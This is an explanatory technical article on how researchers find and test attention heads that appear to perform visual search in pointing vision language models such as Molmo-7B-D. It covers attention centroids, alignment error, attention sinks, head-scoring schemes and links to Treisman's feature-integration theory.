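# Attention heads that carry out visual search in vision language models: how they are found and tested

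## How a vision language model reads an image, and what visual search means

A vision language model (VLM) is a language model that receives an image along with a text prompt and answers in text. Some VLMs can also point. When a user asks where the people in a photograph are, the model writes each person's image coordinates as ordinary text, one person after another. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few attention heads, which are small components of the model, focus on each object while the model writes that object's coordinates, and that changing where these heads focus changes the coordinates. The paper calls them search heads, after visual search, the psychologists' term for finding a target among distractors.

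In psychology, attention means that a person selects part of a scene for fuller processing. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, use an arithmetic operation, also called attention, that computes a weighted average. Researchers who study search heads ask whether this operation performs the psychological kind of selection in certain heads.

### From pixels to image tokens

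A typical VLM joins three networks. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers). A connector, also called a projector or an adapter, converts these vectors into the form the language model expects. The language model then processes them with the words of the prompt. *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training recipe, in which engineers first train only the connector, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen, and then fine-tune the language model on visual tasks. The encoder often comes from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions.

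Molmo is a family of open VLMs from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) released the models and their training data. Haputhanthri and colleagues ran their main analysis of attention on one of them, Molmo-7B-D, so its design matters here.

A pre-processor cuts the picture into square crops of 336 by 336 pixels, typically up to twelve, and adds one low-resolution crop of the whole picture. Neighbouring crops overlap so that details near a border keep some of their context. The encoder divides each crop into patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches, and computes a vector for each. The connector merges the vectors from each two-by-two block of patches into one and maps it to the width of the language model's own vectors, which is 3,584 numbers in Molmo-7B-D. Each crop yields 12 × 12 = 144 of these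 merged vectors, minus any that the overlap duplicates. They are the image tokens, and each covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels in its crop. Other models do this differently. LLaVA-1.5, one of the models that Bi and colleagues examined, passes on 576 image tokens for a single picture of 336 by 336 pixels.

Molmo arranges its image tokens row by row, starting with the low-resolution overview and then the detailed crops, and places the prompt text after them. Most places in a picture therefore appear twice in the sequence, once at low resolution and once at higher resolution. Each image token also contains information from outside its own patch, because the encoder's attention layers mix information from the whole crop into every patch.

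### What an attention head computes

The language model in Molmo-7B-D is Qwen2 7B, which has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each, or 784 in all. Each position in the sequence, whether it holds an image token or a text token, has a vector that every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream.

Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$ when it enters a layer. A head multiplies the vectors by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value:

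$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the comparisons into weights with the softmax function, and averages the values with those weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

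Here $d$ is the length of the query vector, 128 in this model. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to one. If there were three positions with scaled scores of 4, 2 and 0, their weights would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so a small difference in score becomes a large difference in weight. An attention map shows, over the picture, the weights that one head places on the image tokens from a given text position. When researchers write that a head looks at an object, they mean that the weights are high on the tokens covering that object.

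A head's attention map can reflect a token's position as well as its content, because the model rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions in the sequence. The 28 heads of a layer share four sets of keys and values, seven heads to a set, so the maps of heads that share a set differ only because their queries differ.

The vector $o_i$ is the head output. A further matrix $W_O$ maps it back to full width, and the layer adds the contributions of all its heads to the residual stream. A small feed-forward network (an MLP) then makes its own addition. Leaving out the normalisation steps, one layer computes:

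$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{28} W_O^{h}\, o_i^{h}, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(x_i')$$

The MLP works on each position separately, so only attention heads move information from one position to another. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, selects one entry as the next token, appends it to the sequence and runs again. The model takes several runs to write a coordinate such as 38.3.

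In Molmo, the image comes before the question, and each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The vectors at the image tokens are therefore the same whatever the user asks, so the objects relevant to a question have to be selected when later positions read from the image through attention heads. Visual information can also reach a generated token indirectly, when a word of the question reads from the image and the generated token then reads from that word. A head can therefore carry visual information even if it never attends to the image while the model is generating its answer.

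### Pointing as text

Deitke and colleagues trained Molmo to point using a dataset in which annotators picked something in an image, described it and marked every instance of it. The dataset has 2.3 million questions paired with points, on 223,000 images. Because the model learned pointing more slowly than question answering, the team gave the pointing data extra weight, and it made up 28.8 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. The model writes each object's horizontal and vertical position as plain numbers between 0 and 100, so the centre of the image is x="50.0" y="50.0". It numbers the points from top to bottom and left to right, so the last point's number is also the count.

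To find out why pointing helps with counting, Deitke and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the model only on pointing and counting data, varying what each version writes along with the count. They measured percentage accuracy on two sets of counting questions.

| What the model writes | CountBenchQA | PixMo-Count |
|---|---|---|
| The count only | 87.9 | 80.2 |
| Ordered points, then the count | 89.4 | 86.3 |
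| The count, then the points | 81.5 | 77.6 |
| Points in no fixed order, then the count | 85.4 | 74.1 |
| The right number of points at random locations | 85.9 | 76.3 |
| A random number of points at random locations | 76.3 | 75.7 |

The model counts better when it first writes correct locations in a predictable order. Writing more tokens also gives it more computation before it answers, but this does not seem to explain the gain on its own, because random locations use about as many tokens and the model does worse with them than with no points at all. These results don't show how the network finds the correct locations.

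Training does not settle that either. A language model learns by adjusting its parameters to make the desired text more probable, which amounts to minimising

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ of the desired answer. The digits of the coordinates appear in this sum and the attention weights do not. Training does shape the weights, but only so far as a change in them makes the right digits more likely. A network could in principle satisfy the objective without any head that moves from object to object, and Haputhanthri and colleagues stress this point: nothing in the training guarantees that a model which points one object at a time also attends to one object at a time.

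In *MolmoPoint*, a later model from the same institute, Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026) dropped the text coordinates. The model emits a special pointing token, forms a query from it, and compares the query with a key for every image token. It takes the image token with the highest score as the location, which two further tokens then refine. The scoring resembles the attention formula without the values, and the training loss includes a term that penalises a wrong choice, so scores that peak on the right object show that the training worked. Heads in the original Molmo were not directly trained to do this, so if one peaks on the right object, that behaviour needs an explanation.

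The new design also raised accuracy. On Point-Bench, a test of pointing in natural images, MolmoPoint-8B scored 70.7 per cent. Molmo2-8B, which writes coordinates as text, scored 68.7, and Molmo-7B-D scored 61.6. *Molmo2* (2026) attributes Molmo2's gain over the first Molmo to a better image encoder, pointing data in pre-training and a change to token weighting during training.

To write text coordinates, a model must convert a place in the token sequence into a pair of numbers, which it doesn't have to do when it selects an image token. This conversion seems to be brittle. When Clark and colleagues raised the number of crops at test time to 64, MolmoPoint improved slightly on tests of pointing in screenshots, but models with text coordinates fell below 10 per cent, presumably because they had never learned to map so many patches to coordinates. Writing a correct coordinate in Molmo thus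 involves at least finding the object and translating its position into digits, and a head that matters for the digits could contribute to either step.

### Visual search and the binding problem

In a typical laboratory search task, a person looks at a display of scattered items and reports as quickly as possible whether a target is among them. The experimenter varies the number of distractors and measures how much each additional item increases the response time.

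Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, used such tasks to separate two ways of processing a scene. In parallel processing, the visual system handles all items at once, and extra distractors barely slow the search. In serial processing, attention goes to one item after another, and every distractor adds to the time. In their first experiment, six people searched displays of 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The distractors were always brown Ts and green Xs. In one condition the target was any blue letter or any S, so a single feature was enough to identify it. In the other it was a green T, which shares its colour with half of the distractors and its shape with the other half, so only the conjunction of colour and shape identifies it.

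When a target was present, each additional letter added 3.1 milliseconds to the response time in the feature condition and 28.7 in the conjunction condition. For 30 letters, the fitted lines give response times of about half a second in the feature condition and a second and a quarter in the conjunction condition. When a conjunction display held no green T, each letter added 67.1 milliseconds, a little over twice as much as when it held one. A serial search that stops at the target predicts roughly this ratio, because the searcher finds the target on average halfway through the items and has to check all of them when there is none. Two participants who continued for thirteen blocks of trials became faster but showed no sign of switching to parallel search.

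Difficulty alone does not explain the pattern. In another experiment, people looked for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones. This took longer on average than finding the green T, yet search time did not rise in a straight line with the number of items. Treisman and Gelade concluded that the visual system registers features such as colour and shape early and in parallel across the whole field. Focused attention, they argued, is then directed to one location at a time and is the "glue" that joins the features there into an object. Without it, features can combine wrongly into what they called illusory conjunctions.

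The need to link the features that belong to each object is known as the binding problem. Haputhanthri and colleagues illustrate it with a search for a green T among green Ls and red Ts. If a system lists only the features present in the picture, the list is green, red, T and L whether or not the green T is there. To answer correctly, the system must also track which colour belongs to which shape. When it fails, it makes a binding error, such as reporting a blue circle in a picture that contains a blue square and a red circle.

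One remedy would be a separate internal code for every combination, which cognitive scientists call a conjunctive representation. Six colours and six shapes would need 36 codes, and a combination that never occurred in training would have no code. A compositional representation needs only twelve, one for each colour and one for each shape, and can describe new combinations from known parts. But the representations of a green T and a green L overlap, so processing both at the same time can cause interference. Processing objects one at a time avoids this interference and still needs only twelve codes. This is why pointing might help a VLM, if each point comes with a separate act of attention.

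Later experiments found a continuum of search slopes rather than the two classes in Treisman's original theory. They also showed that people use features to guide attention towards likely items, so conjunction search need not check every item. Treisman revised her account. Some competing theories don't divide search into parallel and serial types, and a parallel process with limited capacity can also slow down as items are added. Response times alone therefore don't reveal the mechanism that produced them, and neither do the coordinates a VLM writes.

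### Where a search could take place inside the model

All heads in a transformer layer operate at once, over all the tokens they can read, and the number of layers is fixed. The model can take more sequential steps only by generating more tokens. Serial processing in a pointing VLM therefore means that attention moves from one object to the next as the model generates text, while the image tokens stay the same. In this respect, the process would resemble a person shifting attention across a scene without moving their eyes.

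Clark and colleagues mention agents for operating graphical interfaces that search a screenshot more literally, zooming in or cropping it over several steps, which takes more computation. Each crop gives the model a new image with detail that the previous one lacked, and the sequence of crops shows which regions the system examined and in what order. Molmo's pre-processor also crops images, but it cuts every picture according to its size and shape, regardless of the question. A search by attention heads would happen between these visible operations, with the same image tokens throughout, and researchers have to infer it from the model's internal states.

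Visual search also involves more in VLMs than in laboratory experiments. Treisman and Gelade asked participants whether a target was present. A VLM that points to every person in a photograph has to find many targets, avoid repeating any and stop when none remain.

### Observing a head and intervening on it

Researchers can study an attention head by recording what it does while the model runs normally. They may average its attention maps, measure how far the maps lie from the written coordinates, or score the weight it places on a known region. Bi and colleagues, for example, rank heads by their attention to image tokens. They distinguish such score-based methods from zero ablation, which sets a component's contribution to zero, and activation patching, which replaces an internal state with one from another run or another moment. In both of these, the researcher changes the model's internal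 state and measures the effect on the output.

Researchers can observe that a head attends to the bicycle while the model writes the bicycle's coordinates, but several mechanisms would produce this pattern. The head may supply the location that the digits express. An earlier head may have already supplied it, while the observed head reads the same spot to get the bicycle's colour. The head may also follow the text, because once the model has written the horizontal coordinate, those digits are part of its input and can direct attention to the matching part of the image. Later layers may also not use the head's output.

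Researchers can distinguish some of these cases by intervening on the head's attention. They run the model once normally and once with that attention moved to another object, keeping the image, prompt and preceding text the same, and compare the probabilities of the two objects' coordinates. If the other object's coordinates become more probable than the original's, the head's attention influences the model's output. If the output only gets worse, the evidence is weaker, because almost any damage to a network can have that effect. A lack of change is also weak evidence, because other heads may do the same work. Forcing an attention pattern may also put the model in a state that it never reaches on its own.

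Even if moving the heads' attention cleanly shifts the coordinates, this doesn't show that the heads carry out a search. The model might locate all the people in a photograph at once while it processes the question, store their positions, and then read them off one at a time. Such a model could also have heads that attend to each person in turn and shift the coordinates when their attention is moved, even though it had found everyone before it produced the first coordinate. To show that certain heads carry out a search, the evidence would have to establish that they help select the next object rather than only accompany a selection made elsewhere, that the model depends on them more than on other heads in the same layers, that they pass on information about the object they attend to, and that the choice of the next object takes account of those already visited.

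## Comparing averaged attention with the coordinates the model writes

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether a pointing model, Molmo-7B-D, attends to one object at a time by comparing where it attends with the coordinates it writes. They asked it to count objects in real photographs, recorded its attention while it wrote each pair of coordinates, and overlaid the average on the photograph. In their examples, attention gathers on one object while the model writes one pair of coordinates and on another object while it writes the next. To measure the match, they reduced each attention map to a single position and calculated its distance from the written coordinates.

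### From an attention map to a single position

The calculation starts with one attention map for each layer and each generated token. The equations give a layer a single map, so the maps of its 28 heads must first go into one, presumably by averaging. Number the image tokens, and write $w_j$ for the weight on token $j$ and $\mathbf{r}_j$ for its position in the picture. A denoising step sets every weight at or below 0.9 of the largest one to zero, which leaves the set of tokens

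$$S = \{\, j : w_j > 0.9 \max_k w_k \,\}$$

The attention centroid for generated token $t$ is the weighted average position of what remains:

$$\mathbf{c}_t = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} w_j\,\mathbf{r}_j}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}$$

The last step averages the centroids over the $n_p$ tokens that make up one point $p$:

$$\bar{\mathbf{c}}_p = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{t \in p} \mathbf{c}_t$$

Without denoising, weak attention to the background would pull every centroid towards the middle of the picture. For example, if 30 per cent of the weight on the image falls on an object at (20, 20) and the other 70 per cent spreads evenly over the whole picture, whose middle is (50, 50), the plain centroid is (41, 41). The threshold removes the background attention, which moves the centroid to (20, 20).

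The threshold causes trouble when attention has two peaks. Take weights of 0.30 at (20, 20) and 0.28 at (80, 80). The cut-off is 0.27, so both survive, and the centroid's horizontal position is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 20 + 0.28 \times 80}{0.30 + 0.28} = \frac{28.4}{0.58} \approx 49$$

The vertical coordinate is the same as the horizontal one, so the centroid lies near (49, 49), where there is no object. If the second weight drops to 0.25, it falls below the cut-off and the centroid moves to (20, 20). If the model writes (20, 20), the distance between the centroid and the written coordinates falls from 41 units to zero, although attention has hardly changed.

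In the second case the layer still attends to two objects, giving one five sixths as much weight as the other, but the centroid sits exactly on one of them. Denoising can therefore make divided attention look like attention to one object at a time. The centroid also doesn't measure the amount of attention, because the cut-off scales with the maximum. A layer whose largest weight on the image is 0.30 can have the same centroid as one whose largest weight is 0.003.

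Averaging over tokens can also give the wrong location. If attention is on one object for the first half of a point's tokens and on another for the second half, the average falls between them.

### The error in each layer

The alignment error of a layer is the root-mean-square distance between its centroids and the coordinates in the text. Write $\mathbf{z}_p$ for the coordinates that the model writes for point $p$, and double bars for the distance between two positions. For $N$ points, the usual form of the error is

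$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\lVert \bar{\mathbf{c}}_p - \mathbf{z}_p \rVert^2}$$

Some researchers also average over the two axes, which makes the error smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. In either form, squaring gives large misses a lot of influence. If nine centroids lie 2 units from their coordinates and one lies 40 units away, the error is 12.8, about the same as if all ten were 13 units off, even though the two cases would suggest quite different things about the model.

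In Molmo-7B-D, the error was lowest in layer 19. Haputhanthri and colleagues concluded that the model performs an internal serial search while it writes coordinates, and that intermediate layers represent this search most strongly. In a separate experiment, they found that swapping attention maps also had its largest effect in layer 19.

The error profile by itself supports a narrower conclusion: the strongest attention in layer 19 tends to fall near the place the model is naming. This is still informative because training did not supervise attention directly. But the measure can't distinguish a layer that attends to only one object from one that also attends somewhat less to several others.

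### Before and after training to point

Haputhanthri and colleagues also asked whether learning to point changes attention. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a VLM from Alibaba, to point to each object in a picture, describe it and then answer. They gave the original and the fine-tuned copy the same prompt and compared the two models' centroids.

This comparison measures the distance from the centroid to the object's true location, whereas the Molmo analysis measured the distance to the written coordinates. It also varies the denoising threshold, which the paper calls $\gamma$ here, instead of fixing it at 0.9. Raising $\gamma$ from zero to nearly one narrows what counts from the whole map to only the strongest image token. Varying it shows whether a result depends on the choice of threshold. The researchers marked half an object's size as a reference distance, since a centroid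 closer than that lies roughly on the object.

The fine-tuned model's attention was closer to the objects than the original model's. The original model also attended to objects one after another, but more weakly, so training seems to have strengthened an existing pattern.

The original model was very poor at counting by pointing, so to make a comparison possible, the researchers kept only the cases in which a model wrote coordinates for a correct object. The original model's few successes probably include many easy objects, such as large or isolated ones, and its attention was probably better in those cases than in its failures. If so, the restriction makes the original model look better than it is and understates the effect of training. The two models' correct cases may also involve different objects. Only comparing the models on the same objects would remove that difference.

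The restriction also leaves out mistakes, which are informative because the written coordinates then differ from the true location. When a model points correctly, the two nearly coincide, so attention close to one is close to the other. If the model writes coordinates for an empty patch of table while its attention stays on the cup beside it, the model found the cup but failed to translate the cup's position into digits. If attention also falls on the empty patch, either the model selected the wrong place or its attention followed the digits.

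### Averaging over one point and over a whole answer

Each centroid averages attention over the tokens of one point, so the centroids preserve the order of the points, which an average over the whole answer loses. Suppose a picture shows three people and the model writes ten tokens about each. A head's attention might move from left to right, move from right to left, or stay equally divided among the three. The map averaged over the whole answer would have the same three equal spots in each case.

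In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) measured attention at every generated token, which preserved the order in which heads attended to different parts of the image. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips, asked it to describe each panel in turn, and added up the attention on each panel, weighted by the size of the vectors that the heads read there. In 100 heads that they had selected for following the panel named in a question, attention stayed on the first panel during the first description, moved to the second within a few tokens of the text moving on, and continued this way through all six. A control group of 100 random heads showed no such pattern. When the model described the strip in reverse, attention in the selected heads moved through the panels in reverse too. If attention were averaged over the whole answer, the two orders would look much alike.

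Researchers can also measure how much a head's attention moves. *GRIT* (2026) compares a head's map at each generated token with its mean map over the whole response, and favours heads whose maps vary most. A head that always attends to the same region scores low and can't distinguish one object from the next. High variation alone doesn't mean that a head tracks the text, since attention that moved at random would vary too.

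Averaging attention over the whole answer suits questions about where attention falls overall. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) used such averages to compare models with people. The researchers recorded the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. In a social task, 27 participants chose someone in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to, while the other 22 described the whole scene in a description task. The study was mainly about four small captioning models that the researchers had trained, with Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B as comparisons.

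For the two large models, Christian and colleagues extracted a map from each of Molmo's 784 heads and from each of the 128 heads in Qwen3.5's eight full-attention layers, and averaged each map over all generated tokens. They then looked for the single head that best matched human fixations in each task. Choosing and scoring a head on the same images would favour heads that matched well by chance, so they used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the images into five groups, chose the best head on four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this with each group as the test set. The choice was fairly stable. For Molmo, all five rounds chose the same head in the description task, and three of five did in the social task, where the two best heads had almost identical scores. For Qwen3.5, four of five rounds agreed in the description task and all five in the social task. Selecting heads on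 the same images would have inflated the correlations by no more than 0.003.

The score is a rank correlation between a head's map and each participant's fixation map. People differ a good deal in where they look, so the correlation between two participants averaged only 0.272 in the social task and 0.248 in the description task. The table gives each score as a percentage of the average for that task, before and after removing the general tendency to look at the centre of a picture.

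| Predictor of fixations | Social | Social, centre removed | Description | Description, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo 7B-D, best head | 86 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, best head | 76 | 54 | 66 | 32 |
| Average fixation map from the other images | 74 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| GBVS, a model of visual contrast | 76 | 20 | 92 | 21 |
| Outlines of the people in the picture | 98 | 92 | 80 | 72 |

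In the description task, Molmo's best head scored no better than a map of where people looked in the other 199 pictures. After the researchers removed the centre bias, that map's score vanished, Qwen3.5's fell by about half, and Molmo's hardly fell. Molmo's head therefore contains information about the particular image. Some of its agreement with where people looked may come from simple visual structure, because its maps also correlated with the edges in the image.

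Models in this study can score high without focused attention. Two of the small captioning models spread their attention almost evenly over 195 of 196 patches and still reached 81 to 89 per cent of the human level, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the weights, not on how much they differ. The centroid has the opposite weakness because it discards everything except the peak.

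The comparison also doesn't show the order of attention, because both the model maps and the fixation maps add up attention over time. In the social task, the two Molmo heads that best matched human gaze were in layer 10, whereas attention best matched written coordinates in layer 19. These results don't conflict, because Molmo was answering in prose in the social task and not pointing. But a head that resembles human gaze overall may not follow the objects in a list.

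### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much attention although it carries little content relevant to the task. Language models typically have one near the start of the text. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no token is useful to the head. A sink with a very small value vector can absorb the unneeded weight without adding much to the head's output.

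*See What You Are Told* (2025) describes irrelevant image tokens at fixed places in the picture that receive high attention no matter which text token it comes from. The same few dimensions take on extremely large values in the vectors of these image tokens and in the vector of the token that marks the beginning of the text.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, measured how common this is in ten VLMs. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object and received at least 100 times the average attention for an image token. In seven of the ten models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest. The language model largely determined whether a VLM had sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same image encoder, but sinks received 2 per cent of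 the attention on the image in InternVL3-8B, which uses Qwen2.5 as its language model, and 24 per cent in InternVL3.5-8B, which uses Qwen3.

The researchers traced the effect to the keys. An image token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the key of the language model's own text sink. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens drew 91 to 97 per cent of the attention on the image, whereas a random key of the same length drew at most 9 per cent. To remove a sink, they changed only the part of its key $k_j$ that lies along the text sink's direction $\hat{u}$, and set it to the median for all image tokens:

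$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(\langle k_j, \hat{u}\rangle - \operatorname{median}_{j'}\langle k_{j'}, \hat{u}\rangle\right)\hat{u}$$

In the four models that had sinks and whose layers all attend to the full prompt, the freed attention went back to the text sink. Accuracy changed by at most three points, but the attention maps changed much more. The most-attended image token was never on the object in question before the edit, but afterwards it was on the object in 16 to 72 per cent of images, depending on the model. This happened because the sinks no longer outranked the object, which had gained no attention itself.

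A sink especially distorts a centroid computed only from weights close to the maximum. If a sink in the corner at (2, 2) has a weight of 0.30 and the object being named has 0.20, denoising deletes the object and keeps the sink. The centroid then stays in the corner for every point and the error is large, even though the layer's remaining attention may track each object well. A sink is thus unlikely to explain the low error in layer 19, but strong sinks, rather than weak tracking, may partly explain why the error rises on either side of it.

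The centroid procedure has no separate step for removing sinks. Zhang and colleagues did not test Molmo, whose language model is Qwen2. The 2 per cent figure for a Qwen2.5 language model is mildly reassuring for the comparison between the two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, but it describes attention from the words of the question, while the pointing analysis uses attention during the answer.

Researchers disagree about whether sinks carry information. In the Gemma-4 models, most layers attend only to nearby tokens and can't reach the text sink. Image tokens act as sinks in those layers, and the model uses their content, since removing them changed its output. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that the image encoder's sinks carry coarse information about the whole scene. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the language model mostly ignores the encoder's sinks and develops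 its own on a small, consistent set of image tokens. These findings partly concern different tokens, so they can all be right. An attention map without sinks may show an object's location better but leave out information the model uses.

Another remedy is to compare two maps from the same head. *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) scores image token $n$ by how much the question changes its share $P$ of a head's attention on the image, relative to a reference prompt:

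$$d(n) = \log_2 P_{\text{question}}(n) - \log_2 P_{\text{reference}}(n)$$

A sink that takes half of the attention under both prompts scores zero, while an object whose share rises from 0.05 to 0.20 scores two bits. If a sink adds the same amount to a token's pre-softmax attention score under both prompts, that amount cancels and doesn't change the ranking of tokens. The proof holds within a single head but fails for ratios that researchers compute after averaging several heads, because a sink may affect each head differently. In a pointing trace, researchers could make the same kind of comparison between the map for one object and the maps for the others.

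### Heads, patches and token positions

Averaging across heads can hide a head that tracks the object, even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose that one of the 28 heads in a Molmo layer places 0.60 of its attention on the object being named, another places 0.70 on a sink in the corner, and the rest put no attention on either. In the layer's average, the object has a weight of 0.021 and the sink 0.025. The object falls below nine tenths of the maximum, so denoising removes it and the layer's centroid lands in the corner. A low error also doesn't show how many heads track the object, since one strongly focused head or twenty that agree could produce it. The layer profile suggests where to look for search heads, but researchers need to score heads individually to find them.

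The patch grid limits how precise a centroid can be. Christian and colleagues used a 28 by 28 grid for Molmo and an 8 by 8 grid for Qwen3.5, so on a scale from 0 to 100 the cells are about 3.6 and 12.5 units wide. If attention always fell on the right cell, and objects could lie anywhere within it, the root-mean-square error would be about 1.5 units for Molmo and 5.1 for Qwen3.5. Errors from models with different grids are therefore not directly comparable. Molmo's low-resolution overview has only 12 cells per side, which raises the minimum error to about 3.4 units, so the result can depend on whether an analyst uses the overview or the detailed crops.

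The text position at which attention is measured also matters, because a language model predicts each token at the position before it. When Molmo writes x="38.3", it predicts the first 3 at the opening quotation mark and the 8 at that 3. Attention at the quotation mark can help choose the first digit. Attention at the 3 comes after the model has chosen that digit, so the digit may have directed attention to that part of the picture. An analyst who reads attention one position too late could therefore mistake an effect of the text for its cause.

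Haputhanthri and colleagues define the centroid at "generation time point t", which suggests they use the run that produces token $t$, and so the earlier position. This solves the problem only for the first digit, because the input for every later token of the point includes earlier digits. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports heads that attend to the relevant part of an image at the colon just before the answer. The position before the first digit may therefore be the most informative, and averaging over all of a point's tokens would dilute its signal. The choice of token also matters when attention maps are put to practical use. *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them to locate the parts of objects that people can act on, and its scores depended on whether the maps came from all tokens, only the last output token, or only the nouns.

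### What the error should be compared with

When objects are close together, a small error may not show that attention moves from one to the next. If three people are at (40, 50), (45, 50) and (50, 50), and a layer's centroid stays at (45, 50) while the model points to all three, the error is only 4.1 units.

Shuffling the pairings would reveal a layer whose attention doesn't move. The researcher compares each centroid with the coordinates of a different point in the same answer and recalculates the error. If each centroid is paired with the next person's coordinates, and the last with the first person's, the motionless layer's error is still 4.1, but the error for a layer that follows each person exactly rises from zero to 7.1. The difference in error between correct and shuffled pairings measures how closely attention follows the sequence, whatever the spacing of the objects.

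A model could still beat shuffled pairings without attending to individual objects. Molmo writes its points from top to bottom and left to right, so attention that moved steadily down the image would lie closer to the correct object than to a random one. A stricter test measures how often the centroid is closer to the object being named than to the nearest other object. This also accounts for crowding, because an error of 4 units is large when objects are 5 units apart but small when they are 60 units apart.

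Haputhanthri and colleagues report neither baseline for Molmo. They compare layers with one another, and for Qwen2.5-VL they compare two models and mark half an object's size for reference. In their example pictures, the centroids nearly coincide with the written coordinates when objects are well separated, which makes a centroid that stays in one place an unlikely explanation. But the examples are few and can't establish how often attention picks out the right object in a crowded scene.

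The points a model writes can agree with human fixations on places but not on order, so order needs its own baseline. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) asked two VLMs to list the places they would examine when looking for an object, and compared the lists with human eye movements. In scenes without the object, maps of the models' points correlated with maps of human fixations at 0.45 and 0.40. Zhang tested order separately by comparing each list with shuffled versions of itself, which keep the same places. The models' own order matched the order of human fixations hardly better than the shuffled orders did. However, the prompt had asked for places ranked by likelihood, so the lists may never have represented a sequence of looks.

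With Molmo, researchers could also compare the attention centroid at every token with the coordinates of the previous, current and next objects. If attention reaches the next object before the model writes the first digit of its coordinates, those digits cannot have directed it there. If attention arrives only after the horizontal coordinate is complete, the text may have directed it there.

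## Scoring single heads by where they look

A layer's average attention map can hide a single head that follows an object, so researchers also score heads one at a time. A head's score measures how strongly it attends to the region containing the target. Researchers show the model pictures in which they know the target's position, ask about the target, record every head's attention, and rank the heads by score. The highest-ranked heads become candidates for further tests.

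### The general form of a head score

Published scores look quite different from one another, but Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, showed that most of them follow one scheme. Write $a^h_{ij}$ for the weight that head $h$ places on token $j$ from position $i$. The score of the head on one example $s$, and its overall score, are

$$\theta_h(s) = \frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_{i \in Q_s} \Phi_{j \in K_s}\big[a^h_{ij}\big], \qquad \Theta_h = \Omega_{s}\big[\theta_h(s)\big]$$

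$K_s$ is the set of image tokens that cover the target. The researcher chooses the other three elements. $Q_s$ is the attention source, the text positions whose attention counts, such as the words of the question or the tokens of the answer. $\Phi$ turns the weights on the target into one number, either by adding them up or by giving 1 if the head's largest weight falls on the target and 0 otherwise (the argmax version). $\Omega$ combines the scores across examples, either by averaging them or by counting how often a head ranks near the top.

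Take a small picture with six image tokens, with the target on tokens 2 and 3, and suppose the answer has two tokens. One head's attention might look like this:

| Read from | Image 1 | Image 2 (target) | Image 3 (target) | Images 4–6 together | Start of the text | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer token | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Second answer token | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

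With the sum, the head gets 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 for the first answer token and 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 for the second, so its score on this example is the average, 0.425. With argmax, it gets 1 for the first token, because its largest weight is on image token 2, and 0 for the second, because its largest weight is on the attention sink at the start of the text. The average is 0.5. The second token gets 0 even though the largest weight within the image was on the target both times. Argmax also gives the same score whether the largest weight is 0.30 or 0.99.

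The last step can change which of two heads ranks higher. Suppose one head scores 0.90 on one of ten pictures and 0 on the rest, while a second head scores 0.08 on all ten. The first head has the higher average, at 0.09 compared with 0.08. But if 0.08 is enough to put a head in the top ten for every picture, the second head has a selection frequency of 100 per cent and the first only 10 per cent.

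Earlier studies of text-only language models made these choices in different ways when looking for retrieval heads, which find a passage in a long document and carry it into the answer. The original method reads attention from the answer and uses argmax, while a later one, QRHead, reads it from the prompt and uses the sum.

### Localization heads

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, looked for heads whose attention maps show where a described object is. They used 1,000 pairs of pictures and descriptions from RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs in which each description refers to one object. They selected each head based only on whether it attends to the picture and whether this attention forms a compact cluster. Unlike the scores in the general scheme, their selection doesn't use the target region.

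The procedure uses attention from the last token of the description, because only that token can attend to the whole description. For each head, Kang and colleagues add up this token's attention weights on all image tokens and average the total over the 1,000 pairs. Most heads have low totals. They sort the heads by average total, set a threshold where the curve bends most sharply, and drop every head below it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the threshold is 0.24. They also leave out the first two layers.

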